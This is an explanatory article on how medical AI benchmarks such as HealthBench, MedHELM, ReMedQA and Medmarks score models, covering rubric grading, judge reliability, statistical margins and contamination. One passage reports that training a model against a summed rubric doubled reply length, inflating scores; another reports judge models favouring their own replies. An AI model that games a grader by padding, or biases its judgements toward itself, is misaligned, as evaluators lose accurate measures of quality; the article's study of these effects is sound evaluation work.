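The best-known medical test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail. The tested model reads a conversation and writes only the next reply.

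Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The judge, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own report, grades each criterion separately. It receives the conversation, the reply and the criterion without its points, and labels the criterion as met or not met. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

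The score for one conversation is

score = (points of all the criteria the reply meets, including negative points) / (sum of all positive points)

The benchmark score is the mean over all conversations, clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

### One rubric, marked by hand

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks which painkiller he can use for a sore back. Reply A is short and safe. Reply B is long and mostly sensible, but it recommends three times the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, which could fatally damage his liver. The positive points in an invented rubric for this question add up to 37.

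| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol as the first choice | +8 | Met | Met |
| Warns that ibuprofen and similar drugs raise the risk of bleeding | +10 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Asks about liver disease and alcohol | +5 | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests heat and gentle movement | +4 | Not met | Met |
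| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −9 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 21/37 = 57% | 23/37 = 62% |

Reply B wins, although following it could kill the patient. Even a penalty of 10 points, the largest HealthBench allows, would leave it ahead with 59%. If the rubric's author hadn't thought to include a criterion about unsafe doses, Reply B would have scored 86%.

An average over thousands of conversations can also hide occasional dangerous replies from a model that is usually good. HealthBench therefore has a worst-of-k score, in which the model answers each conversation k times and only the lowest-scoring reply counts. If 5% of a model's replies are dangerous, 16 independent replies will include at least one dangerous reply 56% of the time. The worst-of-k score falls as k rises, even for the same model, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same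 k. Some of the fall comes from judge error, because the lowest of 16 marks is more likely than the others to be one that the judge set too low.

### An ideal answer that nobody may have written

Dividing a reply's points by the total positive points available is a form of oracle normalisation. The baseline is a reply that meets no criteria and earns zero points, and the oracle is a reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one. On a multiple-choice test, the oracle only has to pick options that are already there, whereas the oracle reply for a rubric may never have been written. Sometimes it is impossible to write, for instance if one criterion rewards brevity and a dozen others each ask for another piece of information.

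Real experts can fall far short of this oracle. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), senior hospital physicians answered 250 cases from a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Their answers met seven criteria on average. A model that scores 50% on a rubric may therefore have covered more of it than a good doctor would.

Every conversation counts equally, so a five-point criterion matters more in a rubric with 15 positive points than in one with 60. OpenAI lists GPT-4o at 32.0% on HealthBench and 0.0% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations chosen because models score poorly on them. The mean on the subset may well have been negative before it was clipped to zero.

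### How well the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' 60,896 verdicts, which came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each pairing a reply with a criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

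The measure of agreement is macro F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks "met". The F1 for "not met" works the same way. Macro F1 penalises a judge that defaults to the more common verdict more than accuracy does. Physicians gave the verdict "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always gave it would have 77% accuracy but a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

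As a judge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. This is more reassuring about the judge than about the benchmark score, since both depend on verdicts that physicians often dispute. The check also excludes the more than 48,000 other criteria, most of which physicians wrote for particular conversations.

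Some of the disagreement looks avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where there was genuine medical uncertainty and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Clearer and more complete conversations would help, but probably not much, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician, the criterion and the specialty left most of the remaining variation unexplained.

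### Comparisons with doctors' own answers

OpenAI also had physicians write replies, and Inspect Evals lists the results. Physicians working without AI scored 13%. Those with access to OpenAI's September 2024 models scored 31%. Those with access to the April 2025 models scored 48%, while the April 2025 models alone scored 49%. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors were able to improve on the older models' replies.

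The 13% is weak evidence that doctors give worse advice. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) object in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* that HealthBench rewards "exhaustive, risk-averse responses". A busy doctor tends to write only the two or three things that matter most, as in Reply A. The 48% is more informative because those physicians could start from a model's long reply, but it shows only that they couldn't raise its score. They may have corrected errors that the rubric didn't cover.

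A later test, HealthBench Professional (2026), gave physicians better conditions. It consists of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that physicians were deliberately looking for weaknesses in about a third of the conversations, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest ones by a factor of 3.5. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. The gap between physicians and models is smaller than in the earlier test, which suggests that the conditions matter a great deal, although conversations designed to expose models' weaknesses should also favour physicians. The two tests differ too much to treat the rise in physicians' scores from 13 to 43.7 as an improvement in their performance.

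### Longer replies score higher

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured the effect of length on 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to the medical search tool OpenEvidence. Eight models answered every question and then ranked the answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for which model wrote it and which judged it. Some of that advantage may be justified, since longer answers can contain more useful information.

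For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI introduced a length-adjusted score:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. A reply of 4,000 characters therefore loses 5.9 points out of 100 on Professional and 15.7 on Hard. NAVER, the developer of KMed-31B, reports both kinds of score for models answering without step-by-step reasoning:

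| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

KMed-31B drops from first to third on HealthBench Hard. Its replies there average about 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's replies average about 1,700, short enough to earn a small bonus. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5.

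Training a model against a rubric can make the length problem much worse. NAVER trained its consultation specialist model in two ways. In one, a judge marked every criterion separately and added up the points, as HealthBench does. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating. Adding up points produced the higher score on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 against 50.50, but the replies grew to about twice the length. After length adjustment, adding up points scored 3.82 and the overall rating scored 31.94, and NAVER chose the overall rating.

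The adjustment is crude, however, because it penalises a necessary warning as heavily as padding of the same length. It can also favour very short replies. An empty reply that met no criteria would score 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, four times as much as the long-winded specialist. Publishing both scores with the average length, as NAVER does, lets readers see how much of a lead depends on length.

### A different judge gives a different scale

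If a judge makes random mistakes, it pulls scores towards the middle. Let p be the true share of criteria that a model's replies meet, and let ε be the chance that the judge gets any one verdict wrong. The share it reports is then

reported share = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With an error rate of 15%, a true share of 80% becomes 71% and a true share of 40% becomes 43%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28.

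The reruns by Inspect Evals fit this pattern. They used the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of GPT-4.1:

| Model | Test | OpenAI's report | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HealthBench, 250 conversations | 60 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HealthBench, 250 conversations | 52 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | HealthBench, all 5,000 | 32 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HealthBench, all 5,000 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HealthBench Hard, 250 conversations | 19 | 24.3 |
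| o1 | HealthBench Hard, 250 conversations | 8 | 18.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HealthBench Hard, 250 conversations | 2 | 20.5 |

The high scores fell and the low scores rose. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from well behind o1 to slightly ahead, though the lead is small enough to be chance. Apart from the change of judge, the models wrote new replies, most reruns used only 250 conversations, and the original version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. These other differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 2 to 20.5, given the rerun's standard error of 1.7 points.

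Published scores now come from at least three judges. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for the original HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional, while NAVER used GPT-5-mini for both. KMed-31B's best score on HealthBench Professional, 59.18, therefore can't be read as a tie with the 59.0 that OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 in its ChatGPT for Clinicians product. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 in OpenAI's results and 49.32 in NAVER's. Differences in settings or length adjustment may account for some of that gap, but a reader can't tell how much.

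NAVER used the same judge throughout its own results, which show that an exam score is a poor guide to a HealthBench score. Among ten models that reason before answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest score on the difficult exam questions of MedXpertQA, 71.27, and the lowest on HealthBench Hard, 23.14. KMed-31B scores 58.64 on MedXpertQA and 51.48 on HealthBench Hard.

Part of the explanation is that the two tests reward different behaviour. NAVER trained KMed-31B on simulated consultations in which the user leaves out relevant facts and the example replies ask for them. In the version that answers without reasoning first, training raised the context-awareness score from 8.95 to 36.22 and the completeness score from 21.41 to 45.79. Accuracy rose much less, from 34.90 to 43.98, and the communication score fell slightly. A HealthBench Hard score therefore partly measures how thorough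 a model is and whether it asks for missing information.

### Panels, thresholds and profiles

MedHELM combines verdicts differently, by averaging ratings from a panel of three judge models. It covers 121 kinds of medical work with 37 tests, 13 of which call for free text. The panel rates each free-text reply for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Bedi, Cui and colleagues checked the panel against clinicians on 56 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they found 0.47 between the panel and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians.

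Beating the clinicians' agreement with each other is easy in this case. BERTScore, which automatically measures how similar a reply is to a reference text, reached 0.44 without judging medical content. The sample is also small and comes from only two of the tests. A stronger result is that changing the members of the panel rarely mattered. All seven combinations tried agreed on the best and worst models in 12 of the 13 free-text tests.

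Like *Medmarks*, MedHELM ranks models by win rate, which avoids adding up scores with different meanings but ignores the size of each win. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini tied for first with win rates of 66%, although o3-mini had the higher average score (0.77 against 0.75).

Zheng and colleagues wanted ClinConsensus to reward replies only once they are good enough to use. They set the threshold at seven criteria, the average for the physicians' own answers. If a reply meets s of the 30 criteria, its score is

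score = max(0, s − 6) / 24

A reply that meets six criteria scores 0%, one that meets seven scores 4%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. The average physician's answer therefore scores barely above zero. The top four of the 15 models scored between 37.8 and 38.2, too close together to rank with confidence.

The Clinically Applicable Consistency Score can favour an inconsistent model. Suppose one model meets 10 criteria every time, and another meets 20 half the time and none the other half. Both average 10, but the steady model scores 17% and the erratic one 29%, because the threshold stops terrible replies from lowering the score more than mediocre ones do. A hospital would probably prefer the steady model, and a worst-of-k score would reflect the erratic model's failures.

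PrIME-LLM plots five scores as a five-sided profile and uses its area. If the five axes are evenly spaced and the largest possible area counts as 1, the result is

area score = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

where r₁ to r₅ are the five scores between 0 and 1. Multiplying neighbouring scores makes a weakness more costly than it would be in an ordinary average. It also shrinks the numbers, so that a model with 80% on every axis gets 64%. The order of the axes matters too. A model with three perfect scores and two scores of 50% gets 65% if the weak axes are neighbours and 60% if they aren't, even though its abilities are the same.

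### Judges that favour their own replies

In the study by Ansari and colleagues, each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing rankings of the same answer separates favouritism from quality. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers first most often, and its measured bias was about one place.

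Ansari and colleagues hid the names of the answers' writers from the judges. When they revealed the names, the bias shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. Judges therefore seem to be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning, and hiding the names doesn't reduce the bias. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whether the outside judges were closer to clinical opinion.

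A rubric of yes-or-no criteria leaves less room for taste, but it doesn't stop judge models from favouring their own replies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models mark one another's HealthBench replies and compared each judge with the majority verdict of five large models. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama models showed no clear preference for their own replies. The bias was stronger on negative criteria, which is worrying because those criteria catch harmful advice.

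On a separate test of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it. A benchmark could also exclude any judge related to the tested model, but then the judges would differ between models, and the scores would no longer be on the same scale.

A judge model's bias toward its own answers matters for OpenAI's results, since OpenAI built HealthBench Professional, chose GPT-5.4 as the judge and tested GPT-5.4 on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* raises the more general objection that OpenAI built the benchmark itself. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, which is 1.1 points above Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.4 points above the physicians. Both leads are smaller than the amount by which GPT-5 inflated its own score in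 the study by Pombal and colleagues. GPT-5.4 may be a fairer judge than GPT-5, but we can't tell from the published scores.

In OpenAI's defence, physicians wrote the criteria and other teams can run the test. When NAVER ran it with GPT-5-mini as the judge, Claude Opus 5, a rival company's model, came first with 67.94, against 62.36 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's length adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 59.08 to 57.76.

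## How precise a reported score is

A model that scores 95% on a benchmark would probably score slightly higher or lower on another set of equally good questions. Its score on the same questions might also change on a second run, with a different prompt, or with more time to reason. Some of these differences are larger than the gaps between leading models' scores.

### The margin around a single score

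Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For 95% accuracy on MedQA's 1,273 test items, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273), or 0.61 percentage points. The margin is therefore about 1.2 points either way, and the interval runs from 93.8% to 96.2%. On the 100 medical genetics questions in MMLU, the same accuracy has a margin of 4.3 points.

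MedQA drew its test items at random from a larger collection, so they can reasonably be treated as a random sample. A confidence interval for a MedQA score accounts only for chance variation in that draw, not for errors in the answer key or differences between exam questions and real patients.

The top ten models on Vals AI's MedQA leaderboard score between 95.88% and 96.52%, a range of 0.64 points. With 2,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The margin for the difference between two scores is about 1.2 points if nothing is known about which questions each model missed. By that standard, Qwen 3.5 Plus, in 13th place, is the highest-ranked model that is clearly worse than o1, in first.

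The formula gives too small a margin when questions come in groups. *ClinicalBench*, for example, asks 400 questions about 43 patients, so a model that misreads one patient's notes may miss several questions. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for this grouping, and found that it was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions per passage. Underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

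### Why ten runs do not make the margin much smaller

Running the test again shows how much the model's answers vary, but the questions stay the same. Let x be the model's chance of answering a given item correctly. With K runs on n items, the variance of the average score is

variance = [Var(x) + E(σ²) / K] / n

Var(x) measures how much x differs between items, and E(σ²) is the average variance of the model's marks on a single item. Running the model more times on each item shrinks only the second term.

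Suppose a model always gets 92% of the 1,273 items right, always gets 2% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 6%. Its average accuracy is 95%, with these margins:

| Calculation | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| One run | ±1.20 points |
| Ten runs | ±1.01 points |
| Unlimited runs | ±0.99 points |
| Ten runs, wrongly counted as 12,730 separate questions | ±0.38 points |

Ten answers about one patient are little evidence of how the model would do with other patients. The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the program did mark 12,730 answers.

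Repeated runs show which mistakes are stable. In *ALLMTS* (2026), an unaided language model judged the urgency of 50 cases ten times. It was right every time on 28 cases and wrong every time on 12, so averaging the runs would not have corrected those 12. Scores for free-text answers can vary more between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with quotations, and GPT-5.4-mini's overall score was 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three rounds with identical settings.

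Some researchers try to remove this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model at that setting. A model with a 60% chance of picking the right option can become right every time at zero temperature, so the score no longer measures the model as people use it. Some variation also remains at zero, and *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites research that traces part of it to rounding, which can change because a computer may add numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of requests at once.

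### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, the questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. A paired comparison uses the discordant items, which only one of the models got right. In this invented example, model A scores 95.5% on 1,273 items and model B scores 94.1%:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,180 | 36 |
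| A wrong | 18 | 39 |

Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 1.4 points with a margin of 1.7, so A's lead could easily be luck. The paired calculation uses the 54 discordant items:

SE of the difference = √{[(36 + 18)/n − ((36 − 18)/n)²] / n} = 0.58 points

The margin falls to 1.1 points, but A's lead is now statistically significant. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 18 would occur about 2% of the time.

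On the MedQA leaderboard, o1 made about 70 mistakes on 2,000 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5, in tenth place, made about 82. The difference would be statistically significant in a paired test if both models missed at least 55 of the same questions. That is possible, since strong models often miss the same faulty questions, but the leaderboard gives only total scores, so readers can't check the overlap there.

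A reader who doesn't have the models' individual answers can still estimate the paired standard error of the difference between two scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly on tests outside medicine, and found that this error is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By that rule of thumb, reliably detecting a true difference of half a percentage point between two models near 96% would take about 12,000 questions, more than nine times as many as the MedQA test has.

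Extra runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing cancels much of the variation between questions, so random differences between runs often make up most of the remaining variation. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging over runs.

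Comparing many models on a leaderboard also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

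### Settings that change the score

Statistical margins don't cover the effects of a tester's choices. The table below gives a measured example of each choice, with the effects of item sampling and random variation for comparison. The examples come from Vals AI, the *Medmarks* suite (Warner and colleagues) and *ReMedQA*, a study of rewritten questions (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026). Most show larger effects than is typical.

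| Source of variation | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of items | 95% accuracy on 1,273 items | ±1.2 points |
| Randomness between runs | Grok 4 on M-ARC, options in the same order | 2 points between best and worst run |
| Option order | Grok 4 on M-ARC, options shuffled | 11 points between best and worst run |
| Prompt wording | GPT-5-mini on MedMCQA, options labelled I to IV instead of A to D | 14.7 points lower |
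| Answer extraction | GLM 4.7 on medical calculations, with software tools | Up to 9 points lost to unreadable answers |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 4.5 on MedQA, with and without extended reasoning | 2.7 points |
| Model version | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview on MedQA without extended reasoning, April and September 2025 | 4.7 points |

M-ARC has 100 questions, so Grok 4's 11-point spread is 11 questions. Warner and colleagues ran the test once with the original option order and twice with the options shuffled. They then repeated it with a fixed order to check whether chance alone could explain the spread. For GPT-5.1 the spread was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without, which is much weaker evidence of an order effect. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to order.

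Changing the answer labels to Roman numerals lowered the MedMCQA scores of all three OpenAI models tested by Cocchieri and colleagues, but changed those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B by less than two points. Roman numerals don't make a question medically harder, so the OpenAI models may have handled the labels badly, or the scoring program may have parsed their replies incorrectly.

Extraction problems can also appear when a tester changes another part of the test. Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a program for running code. GLM 4.7 then failed 219 of 1,100 calculation questions that it had previously answered correctly, and in 47% of those cases the marking program could not read an answer in its final message. A limit on reply length can have a similar effect. MiroThinker 1.5 30B reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in 13% of its replies.

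The two Gemini versions carried different dates, so a reader could tell them apart. An undated name is riskier because a company can change the model behind it without telling the people who test it. Cocchieri and colleagues list a dated version of GPT-5-mini but only the undated name "gemini-2.5-flash", which makes the Gemini result harder to reproduce. The company hosting an open-weight model may also compress it to save memory. Warner and colleagues found that compressing models to 8 bits per number made little difference, while 4 bits caused a small but consistent loss.

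### What extra reasoning costs

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, so Warner and colleagues could change the effort while keeping the model the same. Their win rates (the average share of other models beaten) and the estimated cost of running all the automatically marked benchmarks were:

| Model | Effort | Win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20b | Low | 48.2% | $2 |
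| gpt-oss 20b | Medium | 52.0% | $6 |
| gpt-oss 20b | High | 53.6% | $44 |
| gpt-oss 120b | Low | 55.2% | $5 |
| gpt-oss 120b | Medium | 57.7% | $11 |
| gpt-oss 120b | High | 58.7% | $78 |

More effort raised scores on all but two benchmarks, one of which was PubMedQA. Going from medium to high effort added one or two points but cost seven or eight times as much. The larger model at low effort scored higher than the smaller one at high effort, at about a ninth of the cost.

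Comparisons between companies are less controlled, because Warner and colleagues ran each leading model at its default reasoning setting, which was high effort for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, medium for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and no extended reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini came first with a win rate of 66.3%, and Claude was fourth with 62.6%. Some of that gap may come from the settings. Gemini also cost about ten times as much per question as the cheaper leading models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude averaged fewer than 500 tokens per reply, while GLM 4.7, the best open-weight model, used about 2,700 and had a slightly lower win rate.

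### The same question in seven forms

ReMedQA measures whether a model keeps its answer when the form of a question changes. Cocchieri and colleagues took 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU and used each in seven forms:

- the original question;
- the same question with the correct option moved to position D;
- options without labels;
- options with Roman numerals;
- an instruction to pick the three wrong options;
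- the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options";
- an open question with no options.

For the open form, a judge model matches the written answer to one of the original options, and a second judge checks answers that match none of them.

Reliable accuracy, or ReAcc, is the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven forms. Consistency, or ReCon, is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. The averages over the three question sets include:

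| Model | Original form | Hardest form | ReCon | ReAcc | ReAcc without the "none" form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 64.1% | 62.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 63.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 55.2% | 50.7% | 45.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 42.0% | 39.8% | 35.8% | 60.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 24.9% |

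A model's ReAcc can't be higher than its score on the hardest form, which partly explains GPT-5-mini's drop from 90.6% to 58.0%. The hardest form for all five models was the "none" form, which arguably tests a different skill, since the model has to reject every medical answer on offer. Without it, GPT-5-mini's ReAcc is 72.4%, still a substantial drop of 18 points, and Gemini moves ahead of GPT-OSS-120B.

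Some of that drop would occur even if the wording never changed. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each form once, so random variation between runs also counts as unreliability. The invented model with 95% average accuracy would get about 92% of the questions right every time in seven identical runs. Asking each original question seven times would show how much of the drop comes from the changes in form.

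### Giving some questions more weight

Ordinary accuracy counts every question equally. Item response theory, which examiners use to analyse tests, estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, applied it to 80 models and 1,100 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA, with 100 questions in each of 11 topics. They analysed each topic separately with the formula

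P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. If its ability is one unit higher, its chance is 88% on a question with a discrimination of 2, but only 60% on a question with a discrimination of 0.4. The first question therefore reveals much more about ability.

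When every model answers the same questions, this formula ranks the models by a weighted score in which each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's a. A harder question doesn't by itself carry more weight, but knowing each question's difficulty lets researchers put results on one scale when models answer different questions.

In reproductive and endocrine medicine, GPT-5 had slightly higher accuracy than OpenAI's Codex-mini but lower estimated ability, because it missed questions with higher discrimination. Overall, the weighting left the top five models in the same order and moved GPT-4o from seventh to sixth. GPT-4o's ability score was 1.263, against 1.258 and 1.241 for the next two models. The reliability figures imply a typical standard error of about 0.25 for each topic, or at least 0.07 for the average of 11 topics, so these three models are effectively tied. Claude 3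 Opus ranked 23rd overall but first in communication and social science, and that first place is also uncertain because it is based on 100 questions.

The method may be more useful for finding bad questions. Luo and colleagues found 15 difficult questions with negative discrimination, meaning that stronger models were more likely to get them wrong. One, about rapid prototyping, was keyed "All of the above", but the other options were too imprecise for that answer to be sound. Human reviewers still need to check such questions, since strong models can share a misconception. The estimates also depend on the test's settings. Luo and colleagues used low reasoning effort and counted any reply that broke the required format as a failure, so the estimates of medical ability may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

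### Choosing which result to publish

A developer that publishes only its most favourable result can make a model look better without changing the model. For the invented model with 95% accuracy, scores from repeated runs on the same items have a standard deviation of 0.34 points. The best of ten runs will be about half a point above the average, which is most of the gap between first and tenth place on the MedQA leaderboard. Choosing the best of several prompts can raise the score further. The comparison is especially unfair if the developer tunes the prompt for its own model and uses a standard one for competitors.

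The choice of benchmarks can also change a ranking. In *Medmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the automatically marked tests but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, where GPT-5.2 came first. A small change to a suite can reverse a close result. GPT-5.2 ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 14 automatically marked tests in Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, but just below it on the 19 in the later *Medmarks* paper, which also compared more models.

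Developers also copy competitors' scores from reports that used other settings. GPT-5-mini scored 96.06% on MedQA in Vals AI's test and 94.4% in the original form of ReMedQA, where it ran at low reasoning effort on a somewhat different selection of questions. A company whose new model scored 95% could therefore report that model as better or worse than GPT-5-mini, depending on which published score it cited.

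A developer can prevent this by fixing the prompt, the number of runs and the list of benchmarks before seeing any results, then running the competing models under the same conditions. Publishing each model's answers would also let readers make the paired comparison. For one run of MedQA, each model's answers would be a file of 1,273 letters.

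## What scores owe to answer options and memorised questions

A model can choose the right answer in at least three ways, all of which earn the same mark. The question about the invented patient with protruding eyes and an overactive thyroid offered four possible causes, which were iodine deficiency, antibodies that stimulate the thyroid, a viral infection and a pituitary tumour. A model could work out that the patient has Graves' disease and that antibodies cause it, which is the only one of the three routes that is much use to a doctor. It could instead think of Graves' disease only after seeing antibodies among the options, or it could remember the question, or a close copy, from its training data.

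Researchers call the presence of benchmark questions in training data contamination. It is a reasonable worry for MedQA, which anyone has been able to download since 2020. To find out how much each route contributes, they change the test so that one of them stops working:

| Change to the test | What it takes away |
|---|---|
| Hide the options | Recognising the answer |
| Hide the question and show only the options | Working out the case |
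| Replace the right option with "none of the other answers" | Recognising the answer, or recalling its wording |
| Ask about an invented organ | Remembering the question or the medical facts |
| Show half of a question and ask for the rest | Nothing, but an exact match suggests memory |

### The same questions without their options

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave fourteen models 3,076 questions in the usual format. They then hid the options on the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. (In PubMedQA the answer is always yes, no or maybe, so hiding the options changes little.) Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the tested models, judged whether each written answer meant the same as the keyed one. The averages for the twelve models in the main comparison were:

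| Question set | With options | Without options | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 points |
| MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 points |
| MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 points |
| All 2,576 questions | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 points |

GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and the score of the small medical model MedGemma 4B fell the most, from 78.8% to 38.8%. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options, either by ruling some out or by recognising the right one.

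That is probably true, but several other things contribute to the 31-point fall, the simplest of which is guessing. Correcting 82.3% for blind guesses among four options gives (0.823 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 76.4%, so about six points of the fall could come from the loss of lucky guesses.

Some questions also can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA item asks for "the true statement" about a lower second molar in a child, but many statements about that tooth are true. Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't remove such items. If one question in ten were unanswerable without its options, the average would fall by about eight points. To explain the whole fall, 38% of the questions would have to be unanswerable. That seems too many, at least for MedQA, where nearly every question describes a patient and asks for something specific. But even there, a question about the best next step can have several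 reasonable answers, and the judge accepts only the keyed one.

The judge seems accurate. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. With a sample that small, up to about 11% of all rejections could be wrong, and those errors would account for at most five or six points.

Another possible cause is that some models reasoned less without the answer options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without them. MedGemma 27B used only about 180 without them, including the question, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. The multiple-choice prompts were probably longer, so these totals exaggerate the difference. Still, the three models whose accuracy fell the most (Qwen 3.5 9B and the two MedGemma models) also had the largest drops in token use. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training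 makes models rely more on the options, but shorter reasoning could explain the same result.

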